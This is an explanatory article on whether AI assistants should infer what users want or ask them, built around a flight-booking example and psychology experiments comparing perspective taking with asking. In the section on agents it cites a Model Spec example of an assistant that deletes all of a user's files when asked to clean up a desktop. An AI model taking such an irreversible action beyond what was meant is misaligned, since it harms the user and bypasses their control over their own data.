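# Should AI systems infer what people want or ask them?

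## What is the difference between inferring a wish and asking about it?

Few users tell an AI assistant everything they want. The assistant can infer the missing part, which means working out a likely answer from information it already has, or it can ask the user. People face the same choice when they buy someone a present, for instance, and psychologists have compared the two approaches in experiments.

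Suppose a user types "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" without saying whether price or travel time matters more. The assistant finds two available flights that fit the request. One costs €90 and takes nine hours, including a long stop in Madrid. The other is direct, takes three hours and costs €240.

### What the request leaves out

The Lisbon message is an underspecified request: it leaves out something the assistant needs to know to satisfy it. Here the missing information is a preference, which is what a person favours among the available outcomes, whether or not they have said so. Intent is narrower. It is what a person wants from one particular request, and it can differ from their usual preferences. A user who has taken the cheapest flight for years may be travelling to a funeral this Friday and need to land before noon. An assistant with a perfect record of that user's past choices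 would still book the wrong flight.

In *Be Mindwise*, an extract from his 2014 book, the Chicago psychologist Nicholas Epley describes wrongly inferring what his wife would want as a gift. She had always adored dolphins and loved the local aquarium, so he gave her a day there as an animal handler. She returned the gift because she had given birth two months before and was too short of sleep to want to put on a wet suit and hold fish. Epley knew her long-standing tastes but misjudged what she wanted at that moment.

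People leave a lot unsaid, partly because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that the omissions are not random, because people tend to skip what seems obvious to them. That makes silence hard to interpret. For example, a traveller who always buys the cheapest ticket may never think to mention price.

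In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what users leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a report from them. Where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the team compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a wish about the answer itself, such as the criteria for a comparison. Some lacked more than one.

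The sample covers only three people using one tool, so it can't show how common each omission is elsewhere, and it includes only questions that somebody went back to fix. Still, the flight request has similar gaps. "Friday" might mean this week or next, which leaves the scope unclear, and the request is missing a criterion because it doesn't say whether price or time matters more.

### What the assistant has to go on

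An assistant can infer a wish from the wording of the request, the rest of the conversation and any records it can access, such as past bookings or a calendar. It also draws on patterns from its training.

Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished model produces a reply one piece at a time. Because people wrote most of the text, the model's predictions reflect a good deal about people, for example that students look for cheap fares and business travellers dislike long stopovers.

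A model with only this training continues text, and a plausible continuation of a request may not be a helpful reply. Developers therefore train it further, often on human ratings. Usually, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its replies higher. This makes the qualities that raters prefer more common. Whether an assistant responds to the Lisbon request by booking or by asking a question therefore depends partly on which response raters tended to favour.

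The raters also usually aren't the user, so their ratings give information about what people generally like in a reply, but not about whether this traveller is in a hurry this Friday.

Developers also write documents describing how a model should behave. Anthropic, for example, uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training its model Claude.

Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions and traced where the words in the agents' searches came from. The searches then drew less on the user's question and more on what the model had learned in training. This measure is indirect, because they attributed a word to training when it did not appear in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found so far. But it is consistent with their other finding that the answers were still supported by the evidence they cited, but met the user's needs less well. For example, an assistant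 can get every fact about the €90 flight right but have chosen it to suit a typical traveller rather than this user.

### Four ways to respond

With the Lisbon request in hand, the assistant has four options.

| Option | What the assistant does | Information behind the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Infer and act | Books the €90 flight without comment | The request, the conversation, available records and patterns from training |
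| Ask first | Asks whether price or travel time matters more, then books | All of the above, plus the user's answer |
| Act on a stated assumption | Writes "I'm assuming price matters more" and books the €90 flight | The same as for inferring, plus an objection if the user makes one in time |
| Act and accept correction | Books the €90 flight and changes it if the user complains | The same as for inferring at first, then the user's reaction to the actual ticket |

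The second row shows a clarifying question, which the assistant asks to find out what the user wants before it acts. A correction is what the user says or does to fix a wrong guess after the assistant has acted on it.

Stating an assumption is often an easy compromise between inferring and asking, because the user reads a single line and needs to reply only if it is wrong. But a user who doesn't reply may agree with the assumption or may never have read it. The user also needs enough time to object. If the assistant states its assumption in the same message as a booking confirmation, the user can't object before the booking is made, and the statement only helps explain what went wrong if the guess was mistaken.

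OpenAI includes most of these options in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, reproduces the rule as it stood that year. The assistant may ask for details, state or confirm its assumptions, answer according to the most likely reading, or suggest what further information would improve the reply. Trivial questions may waste the user's time, so the assistant should prefer to make an assumption that the user can correct. But it should also consider mistakes that are hard to undo, such as those involving a financial transaction or a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. By default, the assistant attempts the task and mentions what else would help, unless a wrong assumption would have consequences that are too serious, the user's wish is completely unclear, or the task is too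 hard to complete with the information available. A flight booking is a financial transaction, so under this rule the assistant has reason to check before it pays.

Correction has received less attention. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that earlier research on clarifying questions generally treated the conversation as over once the assistant had acted. In their model the user can reply to the action, so the assistant can also learn what the user wants by acting. An action can even reveal more than a question would. A user who sees the €90 ticket may notice that the flight lands after the last train, which nobody had thought to ask about. Learning this way takes a few minutes of the user's time if the ticket is refundable, but costs €90 if it is not. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use such trade-offs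 to calculate when a question is worth asking.

### Old information and new

Psychologists call the human versions of inferring and asking "perspective taking" and "perspective getting." Perspective taking is predicting another person's thoughts or wishes by imagining oneself in their place. Perspective getting is learning them from that person, usually by asking. According to Epley, people who take another's perspective use what they already know about that person to simulate being them. This lets them make full use of knowledge they might otherwise have overlooked, but if they start with a false belief about the person, they can mistake it for something they have discovered. In his experiments with couples, partners who asked first predicted each other's attitudes much better than those who used their imagination.

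An assistant can guess what a user wants without imagining itself in the user's position, so the comparison with perspective taking is loose. But both kinds of guess have the same limit, which can be stated exactly with a little arithmetic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the user's intent as hidden from the assistant, which holds a set of possible intents and a degree of belief in each. Whenever the user says something, the assistant multiplies its belief in each intent by the probability that a user with that intent would have said it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

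The numbers in this Lisbon example are invented. From past bookings, the assistant estimates a 70% chance that price matters more to the user and a 30% chance that time does. It asks, and the user answers, "I have a meeting there at two." Suppose nine in ten users who care more about time would answer like that, but only one in ten who care more about price. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of that answer gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for time and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for price. Rescaling these to add up to 1 raises the probability that time matters more from 30% to about 79%, so the assistant should now lean towards the direct flight.

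Without the answer, the assistant could have analysed the request for an hour and still had no good reason to move from 70%. Inference can correct a careless reading and connect facts the assistant had failed to put together, but once the assistant has taken account of everything available, further inference adds nothing. The person's answer to a question, or a correction from them, gives the assistant a new fact.

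In practice, it is hard to find a case of asking that involves no inference. An assistant booking a flight has to infer that it should ask about the trade-off between price and travel time rather than the colour of the seats. It also has to interpret the reply, since "whatever's reasonable" leaves nearly as much open as the original request. Conversely, if the assistant searches the user's email and finds a complaint to a friend about stopovers, it has learned something new in the user's own words without asking anyone.

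Researchers who test assistants on ambiguous requests now instruct them to both infer and ask. One set of instructions, in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), tells a model to apply well-established conventions without asking, and to seek clarification only where the choice meaningfully changes the outcome. It also warns the model against silently assuming the most familiar reading when a less common one is possible. These instructions are in tension, and the model has to use inference to reconcile them. If a user asks for a flight to Lisbon, the word "flight" all but rules out Lisbon, Ohio, so asking which Lisbon they mean would only annoy them. But the assistant should ask whether they care more about price or travel time, because no convention settles that and the two answers lead to different tickets.

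### Agents that act through the user's accounts

If a chatbot guesses wrong about a flight to Lisbon, it describes the wrong flight and the user can correct it. An agent, an assistant that takes actions itself, buys the wrong ticket. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to explain the difference. A chatbot helps to draft a message, whereas an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply on its own. The user then has no draft to check for a wrong guess.

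Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, and OpenAI introduced a rival, Dots, the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them access.

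OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that these agents, called dots, "find ways to help before you ask". When an agent starts a task unprompted, it has no request to interpret, so it can only infer what the user wants from the task until it checks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and gets the user's approval before starting a refund request. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can also approve a dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

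Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval before it acts in a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from "Always ask", which applies even to reading information, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as elevated risk and offers only for some apps and accounts. It lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review.

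A request for approval is narrower than a clarifying question. It settles whether the agent may do what it proposes, but not whether the agent has understood what the user wants. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. A request for approval would probably have prevented that, because the user would have seen the word "delete". The mistake in the Lisbon booking is harder to catch, because the approval card describes a €90 flight on Friday, which is what the user asked for. A user who taps "Allow" may never find out that there was a direct flight.

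## Do people predict others better by imagining their view or by asking?

Wrong guesses that nobody notices, like the €90 ticket, are also common between people. Psychologists can measure them by asking one person to predict another's answers to a questionnaire, then comparing the predictions with the actual answers. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that used this and similar methods to test whether imagining another person's perspective helps people predict what that person thinks, feels or likes. It found no consistent benefit and, on average, a small loss in accuracy. In the last experiment, some participants were allowed to ask the other person, and their predictions were much more accurate.

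Most people expect perspective taking to work. In a survey, the researchers described one of eight tests to each of 336 people recruited online and asked who would score higher, people who simply took the test or people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. About 68% chose the second group, 16% chose the first and 16% expected no difference. The researchers had initially agreed with the majority, and they ran so many experiments because they kept looking for a situation in which perspective taking would help.

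### Less projection is not the same as more accuracy

People tend to assume that others think or want what they do, which psychologists call egocentric projection. Instructions to take another person's perspective usually reduce this tendency, but whether that improves predictions depends on how alike the two people are.

Suppose Anna and Ben would give the same answer to 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions. If Anna predicts Ben's answers by copying her own, she gets 16 right. If she then tries to see things his way and changes six predictions without knowing where they differ, on average she makes 4.8 correct predictions wrong and 1.2 wrong ones right, which lowers her score to 12.4. If they agreed on only four questions, the same six changes would raise her average score from 4 to 7.6. In both cases, Anna projects her own views less without having learned anything about Ben.

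According to Eyal and colleagues, many earlier experiments were not a fair test because they studied people already known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. With such pairs, anything that moves a person's guess away from their own view makes it more accurate. A fair test needs people and topics that were not chosen for disagreement.

Couples are the clearest case of people who resemble each other. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student or their own spouse, then modeled how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes. People already assumed a lot of agreement, but 65% would have predicted better by relying even more on their own views. This was partly because they had trouble finding other information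 about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the best evidence they had. Among those predicting consumers, 63% relied too much on their own views, compared with only 24% of those predicting a spouse.

Copying one's own answers isn't always the best way to predict someone else's, even for couples. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, had 58 couples predict each other's ratings of 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. Where partners' tastes matched, 57.4% of predictions were exactly right, against 31.2% where they differed. But partners gave the same rating to only 34.5% of the items, so people who always copied their own ratings would have been right only that often. The couples were right 40.2% of the time, so they must have known something about each other beyond their own tastes, even though the researchers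 had chosen fairly uncommon items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles.

### Strangers' faces, smiles and lies

In Experiments 1 to 15, Eyal and colleagues used standard tests in which people judge strangers. In some experiments, participants named the emotion in photographs of faces or body postures, or chose the word that best described what someone was thinking from a picture of their eyes. In others, they separated real smiles from fake ones in short videos, or judged whether a person on video was telling the truth about, for example, a happy childhood memory. Eyal and colleagues told one group to adopt the other person's perspective as if they were that person, and gave a control group no special instruction. The two groups totaled 1,103 people.

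Participants did try to follow the instruction. Perspective takers reported making more effort to adopt the other person's view, took longer over the tests and found them harder. They also projected less on a puzzle included in four of the experiments. In the puzzle, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who know where the violin is tend to overrate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container first, and perspective takers made this mistake less. The researchers left the puzzle out of their accuracy results because projecting less automatically improves the answer.

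On the other tests, perspective takers scored lower overall, but only four of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would be unlikely if the instruction had no effect. Accuracy fell in three of these and rose in one. The rise was on the fake smiles test, where one of the three falls had also occurred, with a different group of people.

These experiments provide little evidence about predicting preferences. The participants knew nothing about the strangers beyond a picture or a few seconds of video, so they had almost no basis for imagining the strangers' views.

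### Partners' tastes and opinions

In experiments 16 to 24, participants had more information about the person whose responses they predicted. Some predicted the responses of their romantic partner, others those of a stranger they had just talked to. They guessed how much the other person would like 37 activities, such as bowling and doing the dishes, or how that person would rate films, jokes, videos or artworks. Some predicted agreement with opinion statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". In the last of these experiments, MBA students acted out a performance appraisal and guessed what the other side thought of the manager's chances of promotion. The comparison between perspective takers and the control group included 825 people.

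Again, perspective taking did not help. On average, perspective takers' predictions were slightly further from the other person's real answers. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of exactly correct predictions or in the correlation between predicted and real answers.

The one encouraging result came from Experiment 22, where perspective takers predicted an average of 6.00 of 21 opinion statements exactly, against 4.89 in the control group. But when the researchers gave the same statements to new couples in Experiment 23, perspective takers averaged 4.03 and the control group 4.64.

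In Experiment 16, some participants had to recall what their partner had said and done about each activity, much as an assistant might check a user's past bookings. The overall result did not change meaningfully when this group replaced the one that imagined being the partner. In most of the other experiments, an additional group had to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they did. This group projected far more, but its accuracy did not fall significantly. As Hoch's results would suggest, people can project much more or somewhat less without judging others noticeably better or worse.

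### How big the effect is

Across all 25 experiments, the effect of perspective taking on accuracy was d = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. The number d, known as Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much scores vary within them:

d = (average of perspective takers − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In Experiment 1, for example, perspective takers correctly identified an average of 17.89 of 24 faces and the control group 19.14, a difference of −1.25. The standard deviation was about 2.35, so the difference was −0.53 standard deviations (−1.25 ÷ 2.35).

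An effect of −0.23 is smaller, and on the same test it would lower the average score by about half a face out of 24. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen perspective taker would beat a randomly chosen member of the control group about 44 times in 100, instead of 50. The confidence interval, which is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, lies wholly below zero, so an average benefit across these tasks is hard to reconcile with the results.

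The evidence that perspective taking makes predictions less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't improve them. A single experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.23, and most of these experiments had between 20 and 50. The loss of accuracy therefore shows up mainly when the results are pooled. Eyal and colleagues also could not explain the loss. They considered whether perspective takers were thinking too hard, but telling people to think hard did not reduce accuracy. Ignoring intuition did not seem to be the problem either, because people told to follow their intuitions did worse than the control group.

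People in the control group were also trying to predict another person, so they were already thinking about that person's views. The experiments show that telling such people to imagine harder adds nothing, but leave open whether a reminder would help someone who would otherwise not consider the other person. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a politician who already knows what citizens think but might forget to consider it before proposing a policy.

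Another possible objection is that people told to take someone's perspective may not really try. In the bargaining experiments in *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025), people who tended to take others' perspectives had more economic success, but instructing people to do so helped only those who actively engaged in it. That study measured bargaining results, not accuracy. Participants in *Perspective Mistaking* also reported more effort and took longer, so lack of engagement is unlikely to explain much of its result.

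### What happened when people asked

For Experiment 25, the researchers recruited 104 heterosexual couples. They had been together for an average of ten years, and 58% were married. In each couple, one partner (the predictor) had to guess the opinions of the other (the target).

The study used 20 opinion statements taken from Hoch. The researchers randomly assigned each predictor to one of five conditions. The control group could use any strategy. Perspective takers spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, then used what they had written to make their predictions. The other three groups spent about five minutes asking their partner about the statements. One group had the full list, one had only the even-numbered statements, and one had only the odd-numbered statements.

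The researchers then separated the partners. The target rated all 20 statements on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and the predictor guessed each rating. The partners had not used the scale when they discussed their opinions, so a predictor who had heard "yes, mostly" still had to decide whether that meant 1 or 2.

| Condition | Exactly correct, out of 20 | Mean error, in scale points | Number the predictor believed correct |
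|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Perspective taking | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Random guessing on a seven-point scale would get about 2.9 of the 20 right. The control group, who had been together for an average of ten years, beat chance by only two statements. Predictors who asked about everything got 8.60 right, so more than half of their predictions were still inexact, though their average error was less than one point on the scale. They had five minutes for 20 statements, which allows only 15 seconds each, and a spoken answer is hard to convert into an exact number.

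Perspective takers had the worst scores on both measures. Their mean error was significantly larger than the control group's, but the difference in exactly correct predictions could easily be due to chance. Participants who asked about all the statements did much better than the control group on every measure, and the differences were significant (d = 1.50 for the number of exactly correct predictions).

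Asking improved accuracy only on the statements people had discussed. The two groups that asked about half the list were as accurate on that half as the group that discussed the whole list, but no better than the control group on the other half.

### Confidence hardly followed accuracy

Across all five groups, predictors believed they had got an average of 13.71 statements exactly right, but they actually got 6.20. Their estimates barely correlated with their actual scores (r = 0.15, not statistically significant).

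Asking raised people's estimates a little. Those who asked about everything estimated their scores 2.2 statements higher than the control group did, but actually scored 3.7 higher. The differences in estimates across the five groups were not significant overall, and neither were the differences in predictors' confidence ratings from 0 to 10. Perspective takers scored lowest but still gave higher estimates than the control group, so they overestimated their scores the most.

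Psychologists had found this kind of overconfidence before. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked dating partners to predict each other's liking for 37 activities. On average, people thought they had matched their partner's answer exactly on 21.8 activities, but they had matched only 10.8. People who were more involved in their relationship were more confident on all four of the study's questionnaires, but neither involvement nor the length of the relationship was consistently associated with greater accuracy. Over six weeks, college roommates' average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, with no significant gain in accuracy.

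Swann and Gill explain this by arguing that a detailed and coherent picture of someone they know makes people feel sure, even about things those details have no bearing on. For example, someone who learns that their partner gives to charity and goes to church may become more certain that the partner has had few lovers.

Results from Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that decades together may not correct errors in predicting a partner's preferences. Their older couples, together for almost 41 years on average, predicted 36.5% of ratings correctly, against 42.2% for younger couples who had been together for about two years. Both groups believed they had got about 62% right. Where partners' tastes differed, the older people's predictions matched their own preferences more often than the younger people's did, which suggests that the older people overestimated how alike they and their partners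 were. The two groups also differed in age and generation, so the study can't show that the length of the relationship caused the difference.

The problem goes beyond couples. In five studies reported in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990), people predicted how a particular peer would respond to various situations and estimated how likely each prediction was to be right. They were much less accurate than they expected, even when the peer was their roommate or someone they had interviewed beforehand. The gap was greatest when they felt very sure or predicted something that most people wouldn't do. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent across more than 10,000 judgments in this research and a companion study.

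In the early experiments in *Perspective Mistaking*, however, people judging strangers' faces and smiles slightly underestimated their own scores. This fits the explanation that a rich picture of someone makes people feel sure of their guesses, since these participants had no such picture of the strangers. That explanation also implies that people may feel the least need to ask those they know best, even when their guesses are poor.

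### Did asking win because it gave away the answers?

An obvious objection to Experiment 25 is that the people who asked had heard the answers, so it is hardly surprising that they did better on the test. Eyal and colleagues themselves compare them to students who ask their teacher for the answers to an exam.

The researchers ran the experiment partly because none of their first 24 had shown how a person could do better than the control group, and they wanted to know whether it was possible. They also wanted to separate imagining someone's view from asking about it, since psychologists sometimes call both "perspective taking". Their main reply to the objection that asking is obviously better is that it was not obvious to the people doing it, since those who had just heard their partner's opinions did not feel much surer than those who were guessing.

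This reply is convincing about confidence but answers only part of the objection. The experiment does not show that asking gives people a deeper understanding of their partner. Predictors who discussed half the list did not improve on the other half, as they should have if they had gained such an understanding.

However, such an improvement was very unlikely because Hoch's statements were deliberately unrelated, so a person's answer to one gives little information about the others. Knowing that your partner would like to spend a year in London or Paris doesn't help you guess their views on police use of force. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that the results would change with statements whose answers tend to go together. Everyday preferences are often related in this way. For example, a traveller who says she hates long stopovers is more likely to pay extra for a direct flight. With related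 questions, people who asked about half could probably have inferred some of the rest, and combining asking with inferring would have looked better than it did here.

The objection also matters less outside the laboratory. Someone buying a present or booking a flight for another person usually needs to know one particular thing, and it doesn't matter if they learn it by being told.

Some details of the design may have made asking look better than it is. The perspective takers spent their five minutes on their partner's daily life, while the askers spent theirs on the statements. A fairer comparison would have had the perspective takers imagine their partner's reaction to each statement. Experiments 22 and 23 tried this and found no consistent benefit, so this difference probably explains little of the gap. The conversation may also have changed the partners' opinions. Partners who had discussed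 all the statements gave more similar ratings than partners in the control group, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.31. Saying an opinion aloud could also make the target more likely to stick to it a few minutes later, which would make it easier to predict.

Each group had only about 20 couples, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of around 0.9 standard deviations or more. The advantage of asking about everything was well above that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. It is much less clear whether perspective taking does worse than no instruction.

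No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of Experiment 25. The closest follow-ups let some people choose whether to ask, which changes the question. In a later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, Epley and Eyal (2019) recommend asking as the most widely effective way to understand someone, but they are two of the three original authors. More recent work, such as *Adolescents’ Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents*, repeats the conclusion that perspective taking reduces egocentric bias without reliably improving accuracy, citing the 2018 experiments.

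## When does asking fail to help, and why do people still guess?

In Experiment 25, people questioned their partners because the researchers told them to. In *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting*, Damen, Pollmann and Grassow (2021) examined how often people ask when they can choose, which they could find no earlier study testing. In their three studies, people predicted a friend's opinions, a stranger's price estimates or a stranger's feelings about money. Many asked nothing, and few asked about everything they had to predict. Asking was associated with better predictions of opinions and prices, but not of feelings about money.

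### Friends with five minutes to talk

The study of opinions was the most similar to Experiment 25. Its 160 pairs of friends had known each other for about eight years on average, and each pair talked on a video call. One friend predicted how the other would rate 21 statements, adapted from Hoch's list, on a seven-point scale. The control group could not discuss the statements first, while another group was told to spend five minutes asking about all of them.

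Two more groups had the same five minutes alone with their friend and could use the time as they liked. The experimenter had just described four ways to predict whether a friend prefers red or green apples, including asking. The experimenter also told one of these groups that research had found asking to be the most effective.

Of the 80 predictors who were free to choose, 24 asked about none of the 21 statements and only 10 asked about all of them. The average was 8.75. Those who had heard that asking works best asked about an average of 10.33 statements, and the others asked about 7.18, but this difference was not statistically significant.

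| Condition | Mean error, in scale points |
|---|---|
| No chance to talk | 1.35 |
| Free to ask | 1.16 |
| Free to ask, and told that asking works best | 1.05 |
| Told to ask about every statement | 0.86 |

The first and last rows are close to the corresponding results for couples in Experiment 25. Telling friends to ask cut their average error by 0.49 points compared with the control group. Leaving them free to ask cut it by only 0.19, so that group missed more than half of the possible improvement.

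The researchers assigned pairs to the four conditions at random, so the instruction to ask very probably caused the gap between the top and bottom rows. Among people who were free to choose how much to ask, those who asked about more statements also made smaller errors, with a strong correlation of −0.70. This correlation is harder to interpret because people who choose to ask more may also take more care over their predictions.

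### What does Kim think it costs?

In the study of prices, 196 people guessed how much a stranger called Kim thought each of ten products cost. Participants could ask her in a text chat what she thought of a product, but not what price she would put on it. Kim was working with the researchers, and her answers followed a script based on one woman's real reactions to the products.

People without the chat missed Kim's estimates by an average of €36.73. Those who could choose whether to use it missed by €29.08, which was significantly better. Those who had to use it before every prediction missed by €31.96, which was not significantly better than having no chat. Damen and colleagues suspect that the compulsory questions felt artificial. Of the 66 people with a choice, 15 asked about all ten products and 25 asked about one or none.

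Half of the participants also learned the real prices and knew that Kim had not seen them. The researchers expected this group to ask more, since they had an obvious reason to think Kim saw things differently. They didn't, but their predictions were more accurate, with an average error across all conditions of about €29, against €36 for people without the prices. Knowing the prices helped nearly as much as being able to question Kim.

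In three other experiments, predictors could choose which items to discuss with a friend, or which ones to watch a stranger discuss on video. They chose some, but too few to predict as accurately as they could have. Damen and colleagues cite research in which even doctors, whose work depends on patients' answers, interrupted their patients within 23 seconds on average.

### Feeling sure already

Overconfidence is one likely reason people guess instead of asking. Before they talked, the friends in the study of opinions estimated how many statements they would predict correctly. Among those free to ask, people with higher estimates asked about fewer statements. One told a friend, "I knew all of this before you said it". But the estimates were almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so the confident people had no good reason to ask less.

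However, the link between confidence and asking was weak. The correlation was −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to −0.01, so it could be close to zero. At −0.22, differences in confidence would account for only about 5% of the variation in how much people asked.

### Feeling that one shouldn't need to ask

Some of the friends seemed to regard prediction as a test of how well they knew each other. One thought that asking all the questions would be "a little bit stupid". Another began to ask about working from home, then stopped and decided to guess. When one target offered to say what they thought, the predictor replied with a guess, and the target didn't pursue it. The result had no consequences, and Damen and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have felt like a game in which asking was cheating. People might ask more when a mistake would have consequences for them.

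Gino and Flynn (2011), in *Give them what they want*, reported five studies in which people appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they had not. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally, and they overestimated how thoughtful an unrequested gift would seem.

Rigoglioso (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the study in which people exchanged real gifts. Recipients made an Amazon wish list of ten products costing $20 to $30 each. Some givers chose from the list, and others chose their own gift at a similar price. Recipients found the listed gifts more thoughtful and more personal. In another study, when recipients named a single gift they would like, givers were better at predicting that recipients would prefer it to an alternative. Givers may treat a list as suggestions and a single request as closer to an instruction.

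It would be unwise to rely much on these five gift studies alone. Many Co-Authors, a website that collects unchecked information from Francesca Gino's co-authors about the data in their joint papers, attributes all five to her. *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* (Lee, Mao and Paulus, 2025) reports that a Harvard investigation concluded she had committed academic misconduct, and that the university revoked her tenure. Gino has said she is innocent, and the article does not connect the finding to the gift paper.

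Research that did not involve Gino offers some support. Damen and colleagues cite Ward and Broniarczyk (2016), who studied gift registries, such as the lists couples draw up before a wedding. Choosing from a registry can frustrate a giver who wants the present to show how well they know the recipient. Such a giver has a reason to guess even if they realize that asking would produce a more welcome gift.

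This motive matters much less for a flight booking. Most travellers would care more about getting the right ticket than about having an assistant work out their stopover preferences without asking.

### Fear of being a nuisance

People may also avoid asking because they expect a question to be unwelcome. The best evidence concerns requests for help rather than questions about preferences. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022), Zhao and Epley offered visitors to a public botanical garden a free instant photograph of themselves if they asked a stranger to take it. Before asking, the visitors predicted how the stranger would feel, and the stranger answered similar questions in private afterwards.

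The 50 people asking expected the helper's inconvenience to average 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the helpers reported an average of 0.51. Three quarters of those asking thought the helper would agree at least partly because it was hard to say no, but only 2% of the helpers gave answers consistent with that. The first stranger asked agreed in all but four cases.

People who expected to cause more inconvenience also felt more anxious about asking (a correlation of 0.42), so fear of being a nuisance may discourage people from asking. But everyone in the analysis did ask, so the experiment could not show how many would otherwise have stayed silent. In a second experiment in the garden, people expected a friend to mind less than a stranger would. They still overestimated the inconvenience, and friends and strangers found helping about equally inconvenient.

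The results suggest that a person about to ask a stranger for a small favour will probably overestimate the stranger's annoyance. They do not show that people welcome every question. Taking a photograph is a single favour that lasts a few seconds and lets the helper feel useful, while answering 21 questions about one's opinions is more work. Researchers have measured the burden of an AI assistant's questions separately.

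### Where asking adds little

Guessing isn't always a mistake, though. In the study of feelings about money, Damen and colleagues told 46 people that a computer would divide imaginary sums between them and a partner, such as seven for one and three for the other. Participants predicted the partner's happiness with each of 30 divisions on a seven-point scale. They could question the partner in a text chat at any time, but only 12 (26%) did. Those 12 were off by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.77 for those who asked nothing.

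Only 12 people asked, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance and is no evidence that asking did harm. Asking could even have helped. People chose whether to ask, and if those who found the task hardest were the most likely to do so, they might have done even worse without the answers.

But the participants also had little to learn from the conversation. Most people react to gaining or losing money in similar ways, and the participants had just considered how each division would make them feel. The partner again followed a script, and the "correct" answers were the average ratings of 26 other people. Someone's own reaction is a good guide to an average like that, and talking to one other person adds little.

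The questions were also often too general. Some people asked only whether their partner would be happier with an equal split or with the larger share. If the partner prefers an equal split, the predictor still doesn't know whether to predict a 4 or a 6 for a seven-to-three division in the partner's favour. Similarly, a traveller who tells an assistant that they like to save money hasn't said whether saving €150 is worth six more hours of travel.

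A person can also learn how someone feels by going through the same experience, instead of asking or guessing from a distance. *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) tested this with 50 pictures that ranged from very unpleasant to pleasant. According to PsyPost's *To understand others' minds, 'being' them beats reading them* (2017), 12 people rated how each picture made them feel while a webcam filmed their faces. Another 73 people then saw the pictures, the videos or both, and predicted the ratings.

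Those who saw the pictures predicted much more accurately than those who saw only the faces. Seeing the face as well as the picture did not help. In a later experiment, the people being filmed tried to make their expressions easy to read, but seeing the pictures still led to more accurate predictions.

Zhou and colleagues call this "getting perspective", but the predictors asked no questions. They also didn't have to imagine the other person's situation, as they would in perspective taking, because they were in it themselves and could use their own reactions as evidence. This is egocentric projection, and it worked because people's reactions to the pictures were more alike than the predictors expected.

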